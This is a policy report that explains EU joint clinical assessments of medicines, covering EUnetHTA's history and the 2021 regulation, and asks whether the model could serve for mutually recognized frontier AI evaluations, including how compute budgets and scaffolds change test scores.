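# Joint cross-border technology assessments as a model for mutually recognized AI evaluations

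## Assessment, appraisal and mutual recognition explained

In a joint technology assessment, several countries review the evidence on a product together and then decide separately what to do about it. European Union countries have assessed certain new medicines this way since January 2025, under an EU regulation. Governments now have a similar problem with artificial intelligence, because a developer trains one model and releases it in many countries. If each of those countries wants to know whether the model could, for example, help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, they need to decide whether each must repeat the tests.

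The number of possible testers is growing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions with a safety institute or similar body that tests models. The American one alone has voluntary testing arrangements with five developers: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will not want to give the same information repeatedly, or wait through many rounds of evaluations that yield the same evidence. But a government that lets a model onto its market answers to its own public for that decision, and may not want to base it on a test it did not run.

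Health authorities have dealt with versions of this problem for decades and have terms for it. No published proposal appears to use the EU medicines system as a template for AI, so the comparison has to start by defining those terms.

### Assessment, appraisal and decision

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the systematic review of what a medicine, device or procedure achieves compared with existing care, done to inform decisions about coverage and price. It differs from marketing authorization, in which a regulator decides whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks and so whether it may be sold at all. The internationally agreed definition, in HTA Glossary's *health technology assessment* entry, is wider. It defines HTA as determining a technology's "value", and includes ethical, legal and organisational effects as well as clinical ones.

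EUPATI's *Health technology assessment process fundamentals*, a training text for patients, divides the work into assessment, appraisal and decision-making. In an invented example, a trial tests a daily tablet in 800 adults with severe asthma. All of them keep using their usual inhaler, and half also take the tablet. Over one year, the patients with only the inhaler have an average of 2.0 serious attacks each, and those who also take the tablet have 1.4. The tablet therefore prevents 0.6 attacks per patient per year, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 0.8. Nobody follows the patients for longer than a year. Assessment means recording all of this and judging how well the investigators ran the trial and how certain the numbers are.

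The manufacturer asks two countries for €3,000 per patient per year, or €5,000 for each attack prevented. Country A is willing to pay up to €6,000 to prevent a serious attack, and its expert committee accepts a single year of data, so it recommends the tablet. Country B has a smaller health budget and will pay at most €2,000 per attack prevented. Its committee recommends against the tablet unless the price falls to €1,200 per patient per year. Both committees read the trial correctly and agree on every number in it. They differ in their appraisal, which is the judgment of what the evidence is worth in one country, given its law, values and budget.

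In the last step, the decision, a minister or an insurance fund agrees or refuses to pay. HTA bodies rarely make this decision, as EUPATI notes. Some countries also give the two earlier steps to separate bodies. In Germany, according to EUPATI's *HTA and decision-making*, an institute called IQWiG carries out the assessment, and the Federal Joint Committee then rates the added benefit.

*Health Technology Assessment for the NHS in England and Wales* (2002) describes assessment as a scientific task whose results are "generalizable", while appraisal adds judgments specific to a context. This difference is the reason for keeping the two steps separate. If that description is right, countries A and B could share one assessment without losing anything, as long as they are asking the same question.

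HTA bodies write that question in a form called PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparator and outcomes. For the asthma tablet, the population is adults with severe asthma, the intervention is the tablet plus the usual inhaler, the comparator is the inhaler alone, and the outcomes are serious attacks, hospital stays and side effects. If doctors in country B already treat such patients with a monthly injection, B's comparator is the injection, and even a good trial against the inhaler alone does not answer B's question. Gsteiger, Bucher and colleagues (2024), in *Technology Assessment vs. Technology Appraisal*, expect European countries to find it harder to agree on a workable set of PICOs than on the methods of assessment.

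Real agencies behave much like the two invented ones. In *Why do health technology assessment coverage recommendations for the same drugs differ*, Nicod (2016) compared how agencies in England, Scotland, Sweden and France handled ten drugs for rare diseases. The agencies considered the same primary trials, but their recommendations diverged on six of the ten drugs. One was imatinib, given after surgery for a tumour of the digestive tract. The evidence did not show a significant gain in overall survival. The English agency counted this against the drug and rejected it. The Scottish agency accepted the uncertainty because the disease is rare, and the French agency accepted it because a trial was still running.

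Ten rare-disease drugs are a small sample, and evidence on such drugs is usually thin. Not every disagreement came from appraisal alone. Nicod found that the agencies sometimes used different secondary studies or economic models, and for one drug they used different comparators. Still, a much larger comparison points the same way. Mela, Lis and colleagues (2024), in *AOTMiT reimbursement recommendations compared to other HTA agencies*, examined 2,496 recommendations by twelve agencies on 464 medicines and found only moderate agreement. The agencies in Norway and Australia rejected some medicines despite acknowledging a clinical benefit.

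The line between assessment and appraisal is less clear than the asthma example suggests. Gsteiger and colleagues compared eleven published pairs of definitions and found none that everyone accepts. The hard cases concern validity. Suppose no trial has compared the tablet with the injection directly, and the manufacturer estimates the difference by combining separate trials. Deciding whether that estimate is good enough to use could be called assessment or appraisal. Gsteiger and colleagues consider this a scientific question and want it settled once for all of Europe, since otherwise one country may reject an estimate on which its neighbour bases a major decision. Their argument is reasonable, although two of the four work for drug companies, Roche and AstraZeneca, which would gain from facing one scientific verdict instead of many.

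A deeper objection is that values enter an assessment before anyone looks at the data. *Advanced therapy medicinal products*, an article on ethics in HTA, acknowledges that the separation of facts from values "remains philosophically difficult to defend" and points to the choice of endpoints and comparators. Someone decided to count asthma attacks rather than, for instance, nights of broken sleep. In a shared assessment, whoever writes the PICO makes some of those choices for every country that later uses the report.

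### What one authority can accept from another

Suppose country A finishes first. Country B can take four different things from it, and each asks for more trust than the one before.

B can take the raw data, meaning the individual patient records, and run its own analysis, trusting only that the records are genuine and complete. It can take the test results, the 0.6 attacks and the margin of error, if it also trusts the people who ran the trial and did the statistics. It can take A's assessment report, and with it A's view of how reliable the trial was and what remains unknown. Or it can take A's decision and pay for the tablet because A does. B would then be adopting A's budget and values along with the science, and would have to pay more than twice its own price ceiling for the asthma tablet.

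One document can be used at several of these levels. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved auditor inspects a manufacturer once on behalf of several regulators. Those regulators then rely "to different extents" on the resulting reports and certificates instead of doing their own inspections, according to the *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) from IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators.

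Three more terms describe how authorities accept each other's work. Harmonization means that they adopt the same rules. Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept each other's results or decisions as if they were their own, even if their rules differ. Reliance is looser, because one authority uses another's work as an input but still makes its own decision. For example, Singapore's device regulator shortens its review of a product that a regulator it trusts has already approved. It asks for proof of that approval and a summary of the technical file, but it can request more and still makes the final decision.

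Usage varies. WHO's *Covid-19 vaccines* safety manual places mutual recognition at the far end of a scale that runs from fully independent decisions ("no reliance") to "full reliance". IMDRF likewise lists recognition as one type of reliance. The practical difference between reliance and recognition is that a relying authority remains accountable for its own decision and can depart from the other authority's view without breaking a promise.

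Mutual recognition in the EU goes back to the Cassis de Dijon case, a dispute over blackcurrant liqueur. On 20 February 1979, the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had created a forbidden barrier to trade by applying its minimum alcohol content for such drinks to imports "lawfully produced and marketed" in another member state. Under the principle that grew out of the judgment, an imported product of this kind is presumed acceptable, but the importing country can rebut that presumption by showing that the product fails to protect a public interest such as health.

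Mutual recognition of liqueur did not require countries to harmonize their recipes first. Recognition without common rules still needs some basis for confidence, and IMDRF advises regulators to recognize another authority's decision only on evidence that its requirements are sufficient to meet their own. An agreement also does not have to cover decisions. Two countries can recognize each other's laboratory results and still disagree about what to allow.

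### Frontier AI evaluations and elicitation

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of what a highly capable AI model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes, describes all three kinds. Capability evaluations measure performance on set tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of hallucinating (stating falsehoods as fact). In safeguard evaluations, or red-teaming, testers attack the system to find weaknesses, for instance by trying to persuade a model to give help it is supposed to refuse.

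A model does not show everything it can do on the first request. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out its full ability through prompts, tools, computing power and time. They may let the model run code, retrain it slightly for the task, or allow it many attempts. Two institutes can easily make different choices, and then the same model gets different scores.

The differences can be large. Testers usually cap the computing power a model may spend on a task by counting tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. For *More compute, more capability*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised that cap on a set of hacking tasks, measuring each task's length by the time a skilled human would need. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model completed tasks of about 40 minutes with 80% success. With a cap of 50 million, it reached the same success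 rate on tasks of about 4 hours.

Such gains depend heavily on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper led by the same institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the compute budgets typical of published evaluations with much larger ones. The average score rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, and by about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It hardly changed on HealthBench, which covers medical questions. Results varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure is based on only twelve problems. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the scores at typical budgets, so an authority that receives only one such score cannot tell how much a larger budget would raise it.

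Besides computing power, evaluators must choose a scaffold, the surrounding software that determines when a model plans, acts and uses tools during a long task. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on the same general-assistant tasks with three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds. That figure needs some discounting because it excludes runs spoiled by a software fault (the gap is 14 points if they count as failures), and the simplest scaffold had a slightly different set of tools. The study is also the work of a single independent researcher. GPT-5.5 varied by no more than about 6 points. Starace also cites a larger study of safety benchmarks in which scaffolds made little difference once the question format stayed the same, so the choice of scaffold may matter more for capability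 tests than for others.

When two testers disagree, often neither has made a mistake. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but says that how far they should standardize prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to rank ten models fairly may use the same prompts and settings for all of them, while one who wants to know the worst that a single model could do will tune them to that model.

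### Portability

An evaluation is portable if an authority that did not commission it can use it without repeating it. Portability is a property of the evaluation, whereas recognition and reliance are things that authorities do. Two governments could therefore sign a mutual recognition agreement and still find that none of their existing test reports contain enough detail for the other to use.

The four levels of acceptance carry over to AI fairly easily. The raw data are the logs of everything the model did during the test, the results are the scores, the assessment report explains how far to trust the scores, and the decision is whether to allow or restrict the model. Shared practices are less developed than in medicine. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI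 evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

The British hacking figures show what can go wrong at the level of results. Suppose country A's institute tests a model with 2.5 million tokens per task and reports 40 minutes, while country B is worried about well-funded attackers who would spend 50 million. A's result is a lower bound, so B learns that the model can manage at least 40 minutes of skilled work, but not that it can manage 4 hours with the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance across a range of budgets and state explicitly how they ran the test. With such a report, B could look up the budget that matches its concern and decide for itself whether 4 hours is too much.

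## EUnetHTA: voluntary joint assessments, 2006 to 2023

From 2006 to 2023, European HTA agencies tried to assess products together and leave the appraisal to each country, as countries A and B could have done with the asthma tablet. They worked through the European Network for Health Technology Assessment (EUnetHTA) with EU funding, but no law obliged them to use the results.

### Five rounds of funding

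The first EUnetHTA project ran from 2006 to 2008 with 35 organisations. Three Joint Actions followed, which the European Commission and national authorities funded together. The first ran from 2010 to 2012 on a budget of €6 million and the second from 2012 to 2015 on €9.5 million, according to the Commission's impact assessment for a proposed law, *Strengthening of the EU Cooperation on Health Technology Assessment (HTA)* (2018). The third had €20 million and ran from June 2016 to June 2021. By then the network had grown to 81 agencies, according to *Building a model of health technology assessment cooperation* (Garrett, Imaz-Iglesia and Willemsen, 2022). Some members advised ministers on what to pay for, while others were regional agencies, or universities with no official role in any decision.

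Joint Actions 1 and 2 together produced 13 clinical assessments, seven on medicines and six on other technologies such as medical devices. They also produced five full HTA reports and 14 guidelines on methods, and held 11 "early dialogues", in which agencies advised companies on trial design. Joint Action 3 aimed for about 80 assessments and completed 43, including 16 on medicines (Willemsen, Ettinger and colleagues, 2022, *EUnetHTA relative effectiveness assessments*).

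By the end of Joint Action 3, one agency usually wrote an assessment, a second supported it and several more reviewed the draft. For a medicine, the manufacturer voluntarily submitted a dossier of evidence, and the agencies tried to publish the assessment soon after the medicine received marketing authorization. Manufacturers could check the draft for factual errors but could not black out parts of what they had submitted. The industry objected, fearing that scientific journals would refuse data that EUnetHTA had already published.

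After Joint Action 3, thirteen of the agencies took on a two-year EU service contract called EUnetHTA 21, mainly to prepare methods for the coming law. The contract started in September 2021. Urbina, Adams and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing cooperation in Health Technology Assessment in Europe* that its results included twenty guidance documents and thirteen templates.

### The HTA Core Model

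EUnetHTA's most lasting product is probably the HTA Core Model, a common framework for writing assessments. It consists of a long list of generic questions about a technology, guidance on how to answer them, and a standard format that pairs each question with its answer. In principle, an agency can take a single answer from another agency's report without adopting the rest.

The model sorts the questions into nine domains. Four are clinical:

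- the health problem and how doctors currently treat it
- the technology's description and technical characteristics
- safety
- clinical effectiveness

The other five cover costs and economic evaluation, ethics, organisation, patient and social aspects, and law. EUnetHTA's joint clinical assessments, which it called relative effectiveness assessments, dealt only with the first four, not these five.

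The split exists because the clinical evidence often comes from worldwide trials, so every agency has the same results. Each country has to find out for itself what a hospital stay costs, or whether there are enough specialists to prescribe a medicine. The network tried joint reports on all nine domains. When the European Commission considered making such reports part of EU law, it dropped the idea at the outset because public authorities, experts and companies had all told it that full reports depend too much on local information.

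The clinical domains are less universal than this suggests. The first describes current treatment, which differs between countries, and the choice of comparator depends on it. From July 2018 EUnetHTA surveyed its members on the draft PICO for each medicine. Willemsen and colleagues report the results of thirteen such surveys, to which an average of fifteen agencies replied. Agreement with the draft averaged 88% for the intervention and 75% for the population, but only 59% for the comparators and 54% for the outcomes. So even agencies that had chosen to cooperate disagreed widely about what to compare the medicine with and what to measure, before anyone had looked at the data.

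### How often agencies used the reports

The European Commission looked at 11 joint assessments from Joint Action 2. The EU had 51 HTA bodies at the time, and agencies in the member states had used each assessment 6.4 times on average. Of those 6.4 uses, only two related directly to a decision. In another 3.3, agencies consulted the report for information or to cross-check their own evidence. The remainder were "other" uses or had no details.

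The number of times agencies used the joint assessments depends on what counts as a use. Under the Commission's strict definition of national uptake, an agency must use the joint report as it would use its own and must not redo the work. EUnetHTA counted more loosely. It reported 46 uses of the first five assessments from Joint Action 3, but some consisted of circulating the report to make people aware of it. At a meeting with the network in 2019, the drug company Johnson & Johnson asked for agreed categories of reuse, according to minutes published by EFPIA (2019), the European drug industry's federation. Counting how many governments use a shared AI evaluation will require such categories too.

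Subject to that caution, reported use of the medicine assessments increased. Garrett (2020), in *Implementation of Joint Assessments*, found 298 reported uses of 27 assessments from Joint Action 3, half of them in national assessment procedures. For medicines whose reports had been out for more than six months, the median number of uses in such procedures was 14.5, up from 6.5 in Joint Action 2. For other technologies, the median fell from 6.5 to 4, although more countries said they had used at least one report. The figures come from a user survey run by Garrett's agency, England's NICE, which was a member of the network.

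Use of the joint assessments varied widely between products. EUnetHTA's *National Uptake and Case Studies*, which counts uses of every kind, lists 22 for the lung cancer drug alectinib and 3 for the tuberculosis drug pretomanid.

Agencies could use a joint report and still repeat the work. Willemsen and colleagues note that in Joint Action 3 the reports on medicines mostly supported national work, whereas the reports on other technologies replaced it in a majority of cases. On the Commission's strict definition, then, the reports on other technologies may have done better despite having fewer uses. A plausible explanation is that most countries have a formal procedure for assessing new medicines, with steps that an agency cannot skip, while decisions about devices are often left to hospitals.

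Outside counts show less use of the joint reports. *Joint Clinical Assessments*, an analysis of citations to EUnetHTA's reports in national ones, found that for six cancer products, an average of five national reports per product cited the joint report. For the other products, only 3 of 30 agencies cited it. The analysis also found no clear reduction in the time before health systems paid for the medicines. Citations probably understate use, since an agency can read a report without citing it, while a survey of the network's own members probably overstates it.

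### Why reports went unused

National procedures run to legal deadlines, and in the first two Joint Actions a joint report could easily arrive after an agency had started or finished its own assessment. Remap Consulting's *EUnetHTA's joint assessments* points out that late reports were less of a problem in countries where medicines usually reach the market later.

The content of the joint reports was another problem. If a report compares a medicine with the wrong treatment, an agency has to redo the central part of the work. Agencies also follow their own rules of evidence. In a survey of methods commissioned by the European Commission, 40 HTA bodies accepted indirect comparisons (estimates drawn from separate trials) and six did not. Four accepted only randomised trials, and ten did not accept patient-reported outcomes, such as questionnaires on quality of life. A single report could satisfy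 all of them only if it presented the evidence in several ways. Common guidelines were of limited help. A Spanish agency interviewed for EUnetHTA's *Implementation report* (2019) warned that agencies can interpret guidelines differently if the guidelines discuss methods without recommending specific steps.

Some agencies doubted the quality of the early reports, or found that the topics did not match their own work plans. Others faced obstacles such as a legal duty to write in the national language or to follow a set report structure. According to Remap Consulting, only seven agencies reused the literature search from the joint assessments. The rest asked the company for the information or searched again themselves. This is surprising, because a literature search is close to raw data and is about the most transferable part of an assessment.

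The Commission thought that all these hurdles stemmed from the uncertain legal status of the joint reports. In 26 member states, national law or procedure governed how HTA was done, and nothing defined the place of a EUnetHTA report in it. The Commission was partly right, because a law can set deadlines and specify what an agency may leave out. But legal status isn't the whole explanation, because the use of medicine reports in national procedures more than doubled between Joint Actions 2 and 3 without any change in their legal status. Garrett attributes the rise mainly to better timing and more relevant topics. The lack of legal status better explains why agencies that used the reports still wrote their own.

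Low use also discouraged the companies whose evidence the network needed. Manufacturers still had to submit a dossier in each country, so a joint one was extra work. In EFPIA's *EUnetHTA – EFPIA Expert Meeting* notes, the industry complained that none of five pilot assessments had replaced any part of a national process. Willemsen and colleagues confirm that companies considered how likely a report was to be reused before they offered a medicine for assessment. With fewer offers, the network produced fewer reports on the medicines that agencies most wanted to know about.

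Meanwhile, countries continued to duplicate each other's work. Researchers working for the Commission found 8 to 15 national reports on each of 20 sampled medicines, with an average of 11.5. The sample included only medicines that at least five countries had assessed, so the typical medicine has fewer. HTA bodies reported that a clinical assessment cost an average of €35,000 if they wrote it and €20,000 if they reviewed one written by the company. At those prices, 11 or 12 clinical reports would cost public bodies about €230,000 to €400,000 per medicine, though the Commission suspected the reported costs were too low.

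### Same medicines, different recommendations

A shared assessment can only remove disagreements that arise from the assessment. The most useful study of how many do is *Differences in Health Technology Assessment Recommendations Among European Jurisdictions* (Vreman, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2020). It covers 92 recommendations from five jurisdictions on 27 medicines that the EU had approved conditionally, meaning on incomplete evidence. The researchers recalculated the share of negative recommendations as they added each step of the national procedure, rather than comparing only the final verdicts. The percentages below cover only the products that each agency assessed.

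| | Clinical evidence only | Cost-effectiveness added | Price terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 7% | 100% | 29% |
| Scotland | 24% | 80% | no significant change |
| France | 32% | 32% | 4% |
| Germany | 92% | 92% | 0% |

In the Netherlands, the fifth jurisdiction, no step made a significant difference. Of the four in the table, England and Wales looked the most generous on the clinical evidence and the strictest once cost was included. NICE had found a clinical benefit in nearly all of these medicines and then judged every one too expensive at the manufacturer's first price. A joint clinical report would not have addressed that disagreement over price.

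Yet the figures in the first column vary widely. Germany does not assess cost-effectiveness, but 92% of its recommendations were still negative. Part of the gap comes from how the study classified verdicts. It counted a finding of no added benefit as negative, but in the last column it relabelled such findings as "restricted" if they led to a lower price. This relabelling takes Germany from 92% to zero, although no agency changed its decision. The percentages also cover different sets of medicines, since Germany had assessed only 7 of the 27 and France 26. Scotland's agency can also reject a medicine because the company sent no dossier, regardless of the evidence. Even so, some of the German gap is probably real disagreement about what weak evidence can prove.

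Agencies choose which products to assess, which complicates every study of this kind. *A Comparison of Reimbursement Recommendations by European HTA Agencies* (Allen, Liberti and colleagues, 2017) found recommendations for England for only 39% of 102 new medicines that the EU authorized between 2008 and 2012.

*Challenges and reforms in Spain's health technology assessment system* compared Spanish payment decisions from 2019 to 2022 with recommendations from England's NICE and French ratings of added clinical benefit. Spain's decisions had no significant relation to the English recommendations. Of 146 uses of medicines that NICE recommended, Spain refused to pay for 76. Its decisions had a weak but significant relation to the French ratings. Spain paid for 65% of the uses that France placed in its top three grades and 40% of those in the bottom two. The French grade is mainly a judgment about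 clinical effect, while the English recommendation also takes cost into account. The contrast fits the idea that clinical findings carry over between countries better than judgments about value, but the correlation is too weak to establish it.

Agencies sometimes disagree about both evidence and value. Mela and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 medicines by Zhou and colleagues, who found poor agreement between England, Scotland and Canada. All the kappa scores were below 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Canada differed on evidence by giving more weight than the others to open-label trials, in which patients know what they are taking, and on value by giving more weight to cost–utility analysis.

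A case study in the European Commission's impact assessment shows the two kinds of disagreement. Twelve agencies in eleven countries assessed the same medicine for advanced cancer between 2011 and 2016, all relying mainly on the same randomised trial. Three of them added an indirect comparison with another treatment, and four drew on further sources, such as a second trial or an observational study. A joint report could have settled whether those additions were sound, but not whether a country should pay for the medicine. One country refused to pay because the medicine was not cost-effective, then changed its decision when the manufacturer lowered the price.

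### A failure or a foundation

The Commission's account supports the view that voluntary cooperation failed. Negotiating the contract for Joint Action 3 took nearly a year, and more than a year after the start, agencies leading key parts of the work still lacked staff. The network built a new IT system for each project, and output dropped in the gaps between grants. After a decade of cooperation, most member states still performed their own assessment even when a European one existed. The Commission was arguing for a law at the time, so it had a reason to stress the faults, and it wrote before Joint Action 3 had published more than a few reports. But members of the network later reached similar conclusions. Garrett and colleagues wrote that staff left as each project neared its end and their contracts ran out, and that voluntary participation made it hard to put teams together or to know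 whether anyone would use the output.

Others see those years as the period when agencies worked out how to do joint assessments. Respondents to the Commission's public consultation named shared knowledge and trust between agencies among the main benefits, and a count of reports used measures neither. According to the recitals of the 2021 law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)51* (2021), the Joint Actions identified the nine domains. The law also requires the new system to take EUnetHTA's methods into account. Urbina and colleagues, who took part in EUnetHTA 21, report that the consortium wrote some of its templates to help the Commission draft the detailed rules.

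These readings are compatible because the network had two aims and did much better at one. It developed common methods but did not stop countries from repeating each other's work on medicines. It is harder to say whether developing those methods needed fifteen years and more than €35 million. Some of the most useful findings, such as the low agreement on comparators, came only once agencies were working on real products and deadlines. A committee drafting a law from scratch would probably have missed them.

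EUnetHTA 21 was supposed to test the new methods on medicines before the law took effect. It completed two pilot assessments of medical devices, but no manufacturer submitted the evidence for a full pilot on a medicine. The consortium could only practise the first step, choosing research questions, for three recently recommended medicines. This was slow because participants did not agree on basic terms and some had little experience of turning a policy question into a PICO. In 2018, the Commission had predicted that companies would become less willing to submit evidence while they could not be sure that countries would use the result.

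## The EU regulation on joint clinical assessments

On 31 January 2018, the European Commission proposed a law to stop national agencies from redoing joint work, as they had often done with EUnetHTA's reports. Article 8 of the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) caused the most trouble. It would have required member states to "apply" each joint clinical assessment (JCA) report in their own assessments. It would also have barred them from carrying out "a clinical assessment or an equivalent assessment process" on a product once work on its joint report had begun.

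Countries would have kept control of everything else. They could have chosen not to assess a product. If they did assess it, they would have taken the clinical findings from the joint report, studied costs, ethics and organisation themselves, and drawn their own conclusion about its overall value. In the asthma example, country B could still have refused to pay €3,000 a year for the tablet, but its agency could not have re-examined the trial. An agency could have departed from the common rules only for a public health reason specific to its country, and would have had to justify the departure to the Commission.

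The Commission based the proposal on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows the EU to align national rules for the sake of the internal market. On this view, a company that must meet different evidence requirements in each country faces a barrier to trade.

### Objections from parliaments and governments

National parliaments can object to an EU proposal on grounds of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The German Bundestag, the French Senate and the Czech Chamber of Deputies objected to the proposed regulation on these grounds, and both houses of the Polish parliament raised similar concerns, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on health technology assessment and amending Directive 2011/24/EU* (2018), a note for a meeting of health ministers. The Irish and Portuguese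 parliaments broadly welcomed the proposal.

The EU treaty leaves health policy and the organisation of medical care to the member states. The German Bundestag argued in its *Reasoned opinion within the meaning of Article 6 of Protocol No 2* (2018) that clinical assessments largely determine whether a health system pays for a medicine and at what price. A country that has to adopt somebody else's assessment therefore loses some control over those decisions.

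This argument is stronger in Germany than in countries that apply a cost threshold, because the German finding on added clinical benefit has more influence on what follows. The Bundestag also feared that a European procedure would devalue German assessment standards, and asked whether better-organised voluntary cooperation could achieve the same aims.

Most governments agreed with the objectors and favored voluntary cooperation when they negotiated the regulation in the Council. Several delegations called it practically impossible to separate the clinical part of an assessment from the economic part. If they were right, countries could not share assessments and still make their own appraisals, in medicine or any other field.

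But the difficulty may be narrower. An economic model needs clinical numbers in a particular form, such as the number of attacks among patients who have already been in hospital. If the joint report lacks that number and the law forbids the national agency to calculate it, the agency cannot finish its economic work. This is a good reason to let agencies do their own clinical analysis, but not to refuse a shared report.

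The Commission took the low use of EUnetHTA's joint reports as proof that use had to be compulsory, while its opponents took it as a sign that national systems were too different for more joint work. Some governments doubted that duplication was a problem. A minority of governments defended Article 8, fearing that countries would not act on recommendations. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected the first version of the proposal's impact assessment and still had reservations about compulsory use when it passed the second.

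### The 2021 compromise

The European Parliament also wanted the joint reports to bind countries, but its *Health technology assessment (HTA)* acknowledges that the Parliament had to give way. Negotiators reached a deal in June 2021. In return for dropping this demand, the Parliament obtained two safeguards, which appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on health technology assessment and amending Directive 2011/24/EU* (2021). Countries must attach the joint report to their national one and explain how they considered it.

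The result was *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, signed on 15 December 2021. It differs from the proposal on most of the points that governments had disputed.

| | 2018 proposal | 2021 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the joint report | Countries must "apply" it | Countries must "give due consideration" to it |
| National clinical work on the same product | Forbidden | Allowed, including with other comparators or methods |
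| Methods for national clinical assessments | Common rules compulsory | Common guidance optional |
| If countries disagree about a report | Simple majority approves it | Report includes the dissenting scientific opinions |
| Commission's role | Co-chairs the group, may comment on drafts, checks substance and procedure | Provides the secretariat, does not comment on content, checks procedure only |
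| Treaty basis | Internal market | Internal market and public health |

Both texts limit the joint report to the size of a product's effects and the certainty of the evidence. The dispute was mainly about how much freedom national agencies should have after receiving the report, and the governments won.

### From application to published report

The Coordination Group, a body of member state representatives, runs the system. Its members come mainly from HTA agencies, and each country has one vote. A subgroup supervises individual assessments, while Commission staff act as secretariat and handle correspondence with companies.

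Each JCA runs alongside the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) review for marketing authorization, which the European Commission then grants or refuses for the whole EU. The two reviews are separate, but the JCA's timetable follows the EMA's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1381* (2024) sets most of the deadlines. Some are shorter if the EMA is accelerating its review, or if the company wants to add a new use to a medicine that already has a joint report.

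| Step | Usual deadline | Accelerated review or new use |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup settles the research questions | 10 days after the EMA committee adopts its list of questions | 75 days after the EMA validates the application |
| Company submits its evidence | 100 days after the request | 60 days |
| Commission checks that the evidence is complete | 15 working days | 10 working days |
| Company supplies missing evidence | 15 days, or 7 for minor gaps | 10 days, or 7 for minor gaps |
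| Company checks the draft for factual errors | 7 days | 5 days |

**Choosing the assessors.** A company must send the secretariat its proposed product description and an overview of its clinical evidence at the same time as it applies to the EMA. The subgroup appoints an assessor and a co-assessor from two different countries, based on the expertise needed to assess the medicine. If the company received joint advice on its trials, the people who gave that advice should not assess the results unless nobody else has the necessary expertise. The secretariat also looks for patients and clinicians to consult, who must pass a conflict-of-interest check and sign a confidentiality agreement.

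The assessor drafts the assessment's questions as a PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcomes) and sends it to all the countries. Each country consults nationally and replies with what it needs. The assessor then merges the replies into as few sets of questions as possible.

Suppose four countries reply about the asthma tablet. Country A wants a comparison with the inhaler alone. B and C want one with the monthly injection. D accepts the inhaler as the comparator but wants results only for patients who went to hospital in the past year. The assessor can merge the requests from B and C, which leaves three PICOs. The subgroup discusses these at a meeting, along with comments from the patients and clinicians, and settles the final list.

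EUnetHTA's members had often disagreed about comparators, and the regulation does not try to make them agree. The scope must be "inclusive", so B can have its injection included as a comparator even if most of Europe never uses it. This also eases the worry that whoever writes the PICO makes value choices for everyone, because each country can ask for the comparison and outcomes that matter to it. Testers of an AI model could likewise run it at every computing budget that a participating government asks for. However, an inclusive scope means more work, much of it for the company.

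**Collecting the evidence.** The Commission sends the company the final PICOs and asks for a dossier. The company can ask for a meeting, within 20 days of the decision on scope, to have the questions explained. The dossier must address every question and include all available studies that could inform the assessment. If the only trial compared the tablet with the inhaler, the company will probably have to make an indirect comparison with the injection. The Commission can extend the 100 days in justified cases, but the dossier must arrive at least 45 days before the expected date of the EMA committee's opinion.

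If the dossier is incomplete, the company gets one more chance to complete it. If the dossier is still incomplete, the Coordination Group stops the assessment, and the Commission publishes a statement explaining why. Countries may then request the evidence themselves. If a country receives the missing material, it has to share it with the others, and the group can restart the JCA within six months of the original deadline.

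**Writing and checking the draft.** The assessor writes the report with the co-assessor's help. They can give the company 7 to 30 days to supply more data, and can consult sources such as patient registries. The other members of the subgroup comment on the draft first, then the patients and clinicians. The company sees the revised draft last. It may point out technical or factual errors, and it may identify commercial secrets if it justifies the claim, but it may not comment on the results. For example, it can correct a wrong number of patients but can't argue that the assessor was too harsh about the trial's design.

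The EMA sends its committee's assessment report within 7 days of the committee's opinion. The subgroup must finish its report by the day the Commission authorizes the medicine, and the Coordination Group must endorse that report no later than 30 days after authorization. The Coordination Group tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, the report includes the dissenting opinions with their scientific grounds and counts as endorsed.

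The Commission then has 10 working days to check whether the assessors followed the procedure. It can send a report back for correction but cannot ask for a different scientific finding. If it is satisfied, it publishes the report. If the corrected version still breaks the rules, the Commission shares it with the member states on a secure site, and only a summary appears in the group's annual report.

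### What countries share and what they keep

A JCA report may not contain any value judgment or any conclusion on a product's overall clinical added value. The European Parliament and Council specify in a recital, an introductory paragraph explaining the law's purpose, that assessors may not rank the outcomes, recommend which patients should receive the product, or say where it belongs in treatment. For the asthma tablet, assessors could report the 0.6 attacks prevented, the margin of error and the lack of data beyond one year. They could not call the benefit "considerable" or say that it makes up for the side effects.

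This restriction goes further than many agencies go in their own reports, and it can make a JCA frustrating to read, since the report stops before giving the answer most readers want. But it made the system acceptable to governments that had refused to hand over their decisions.

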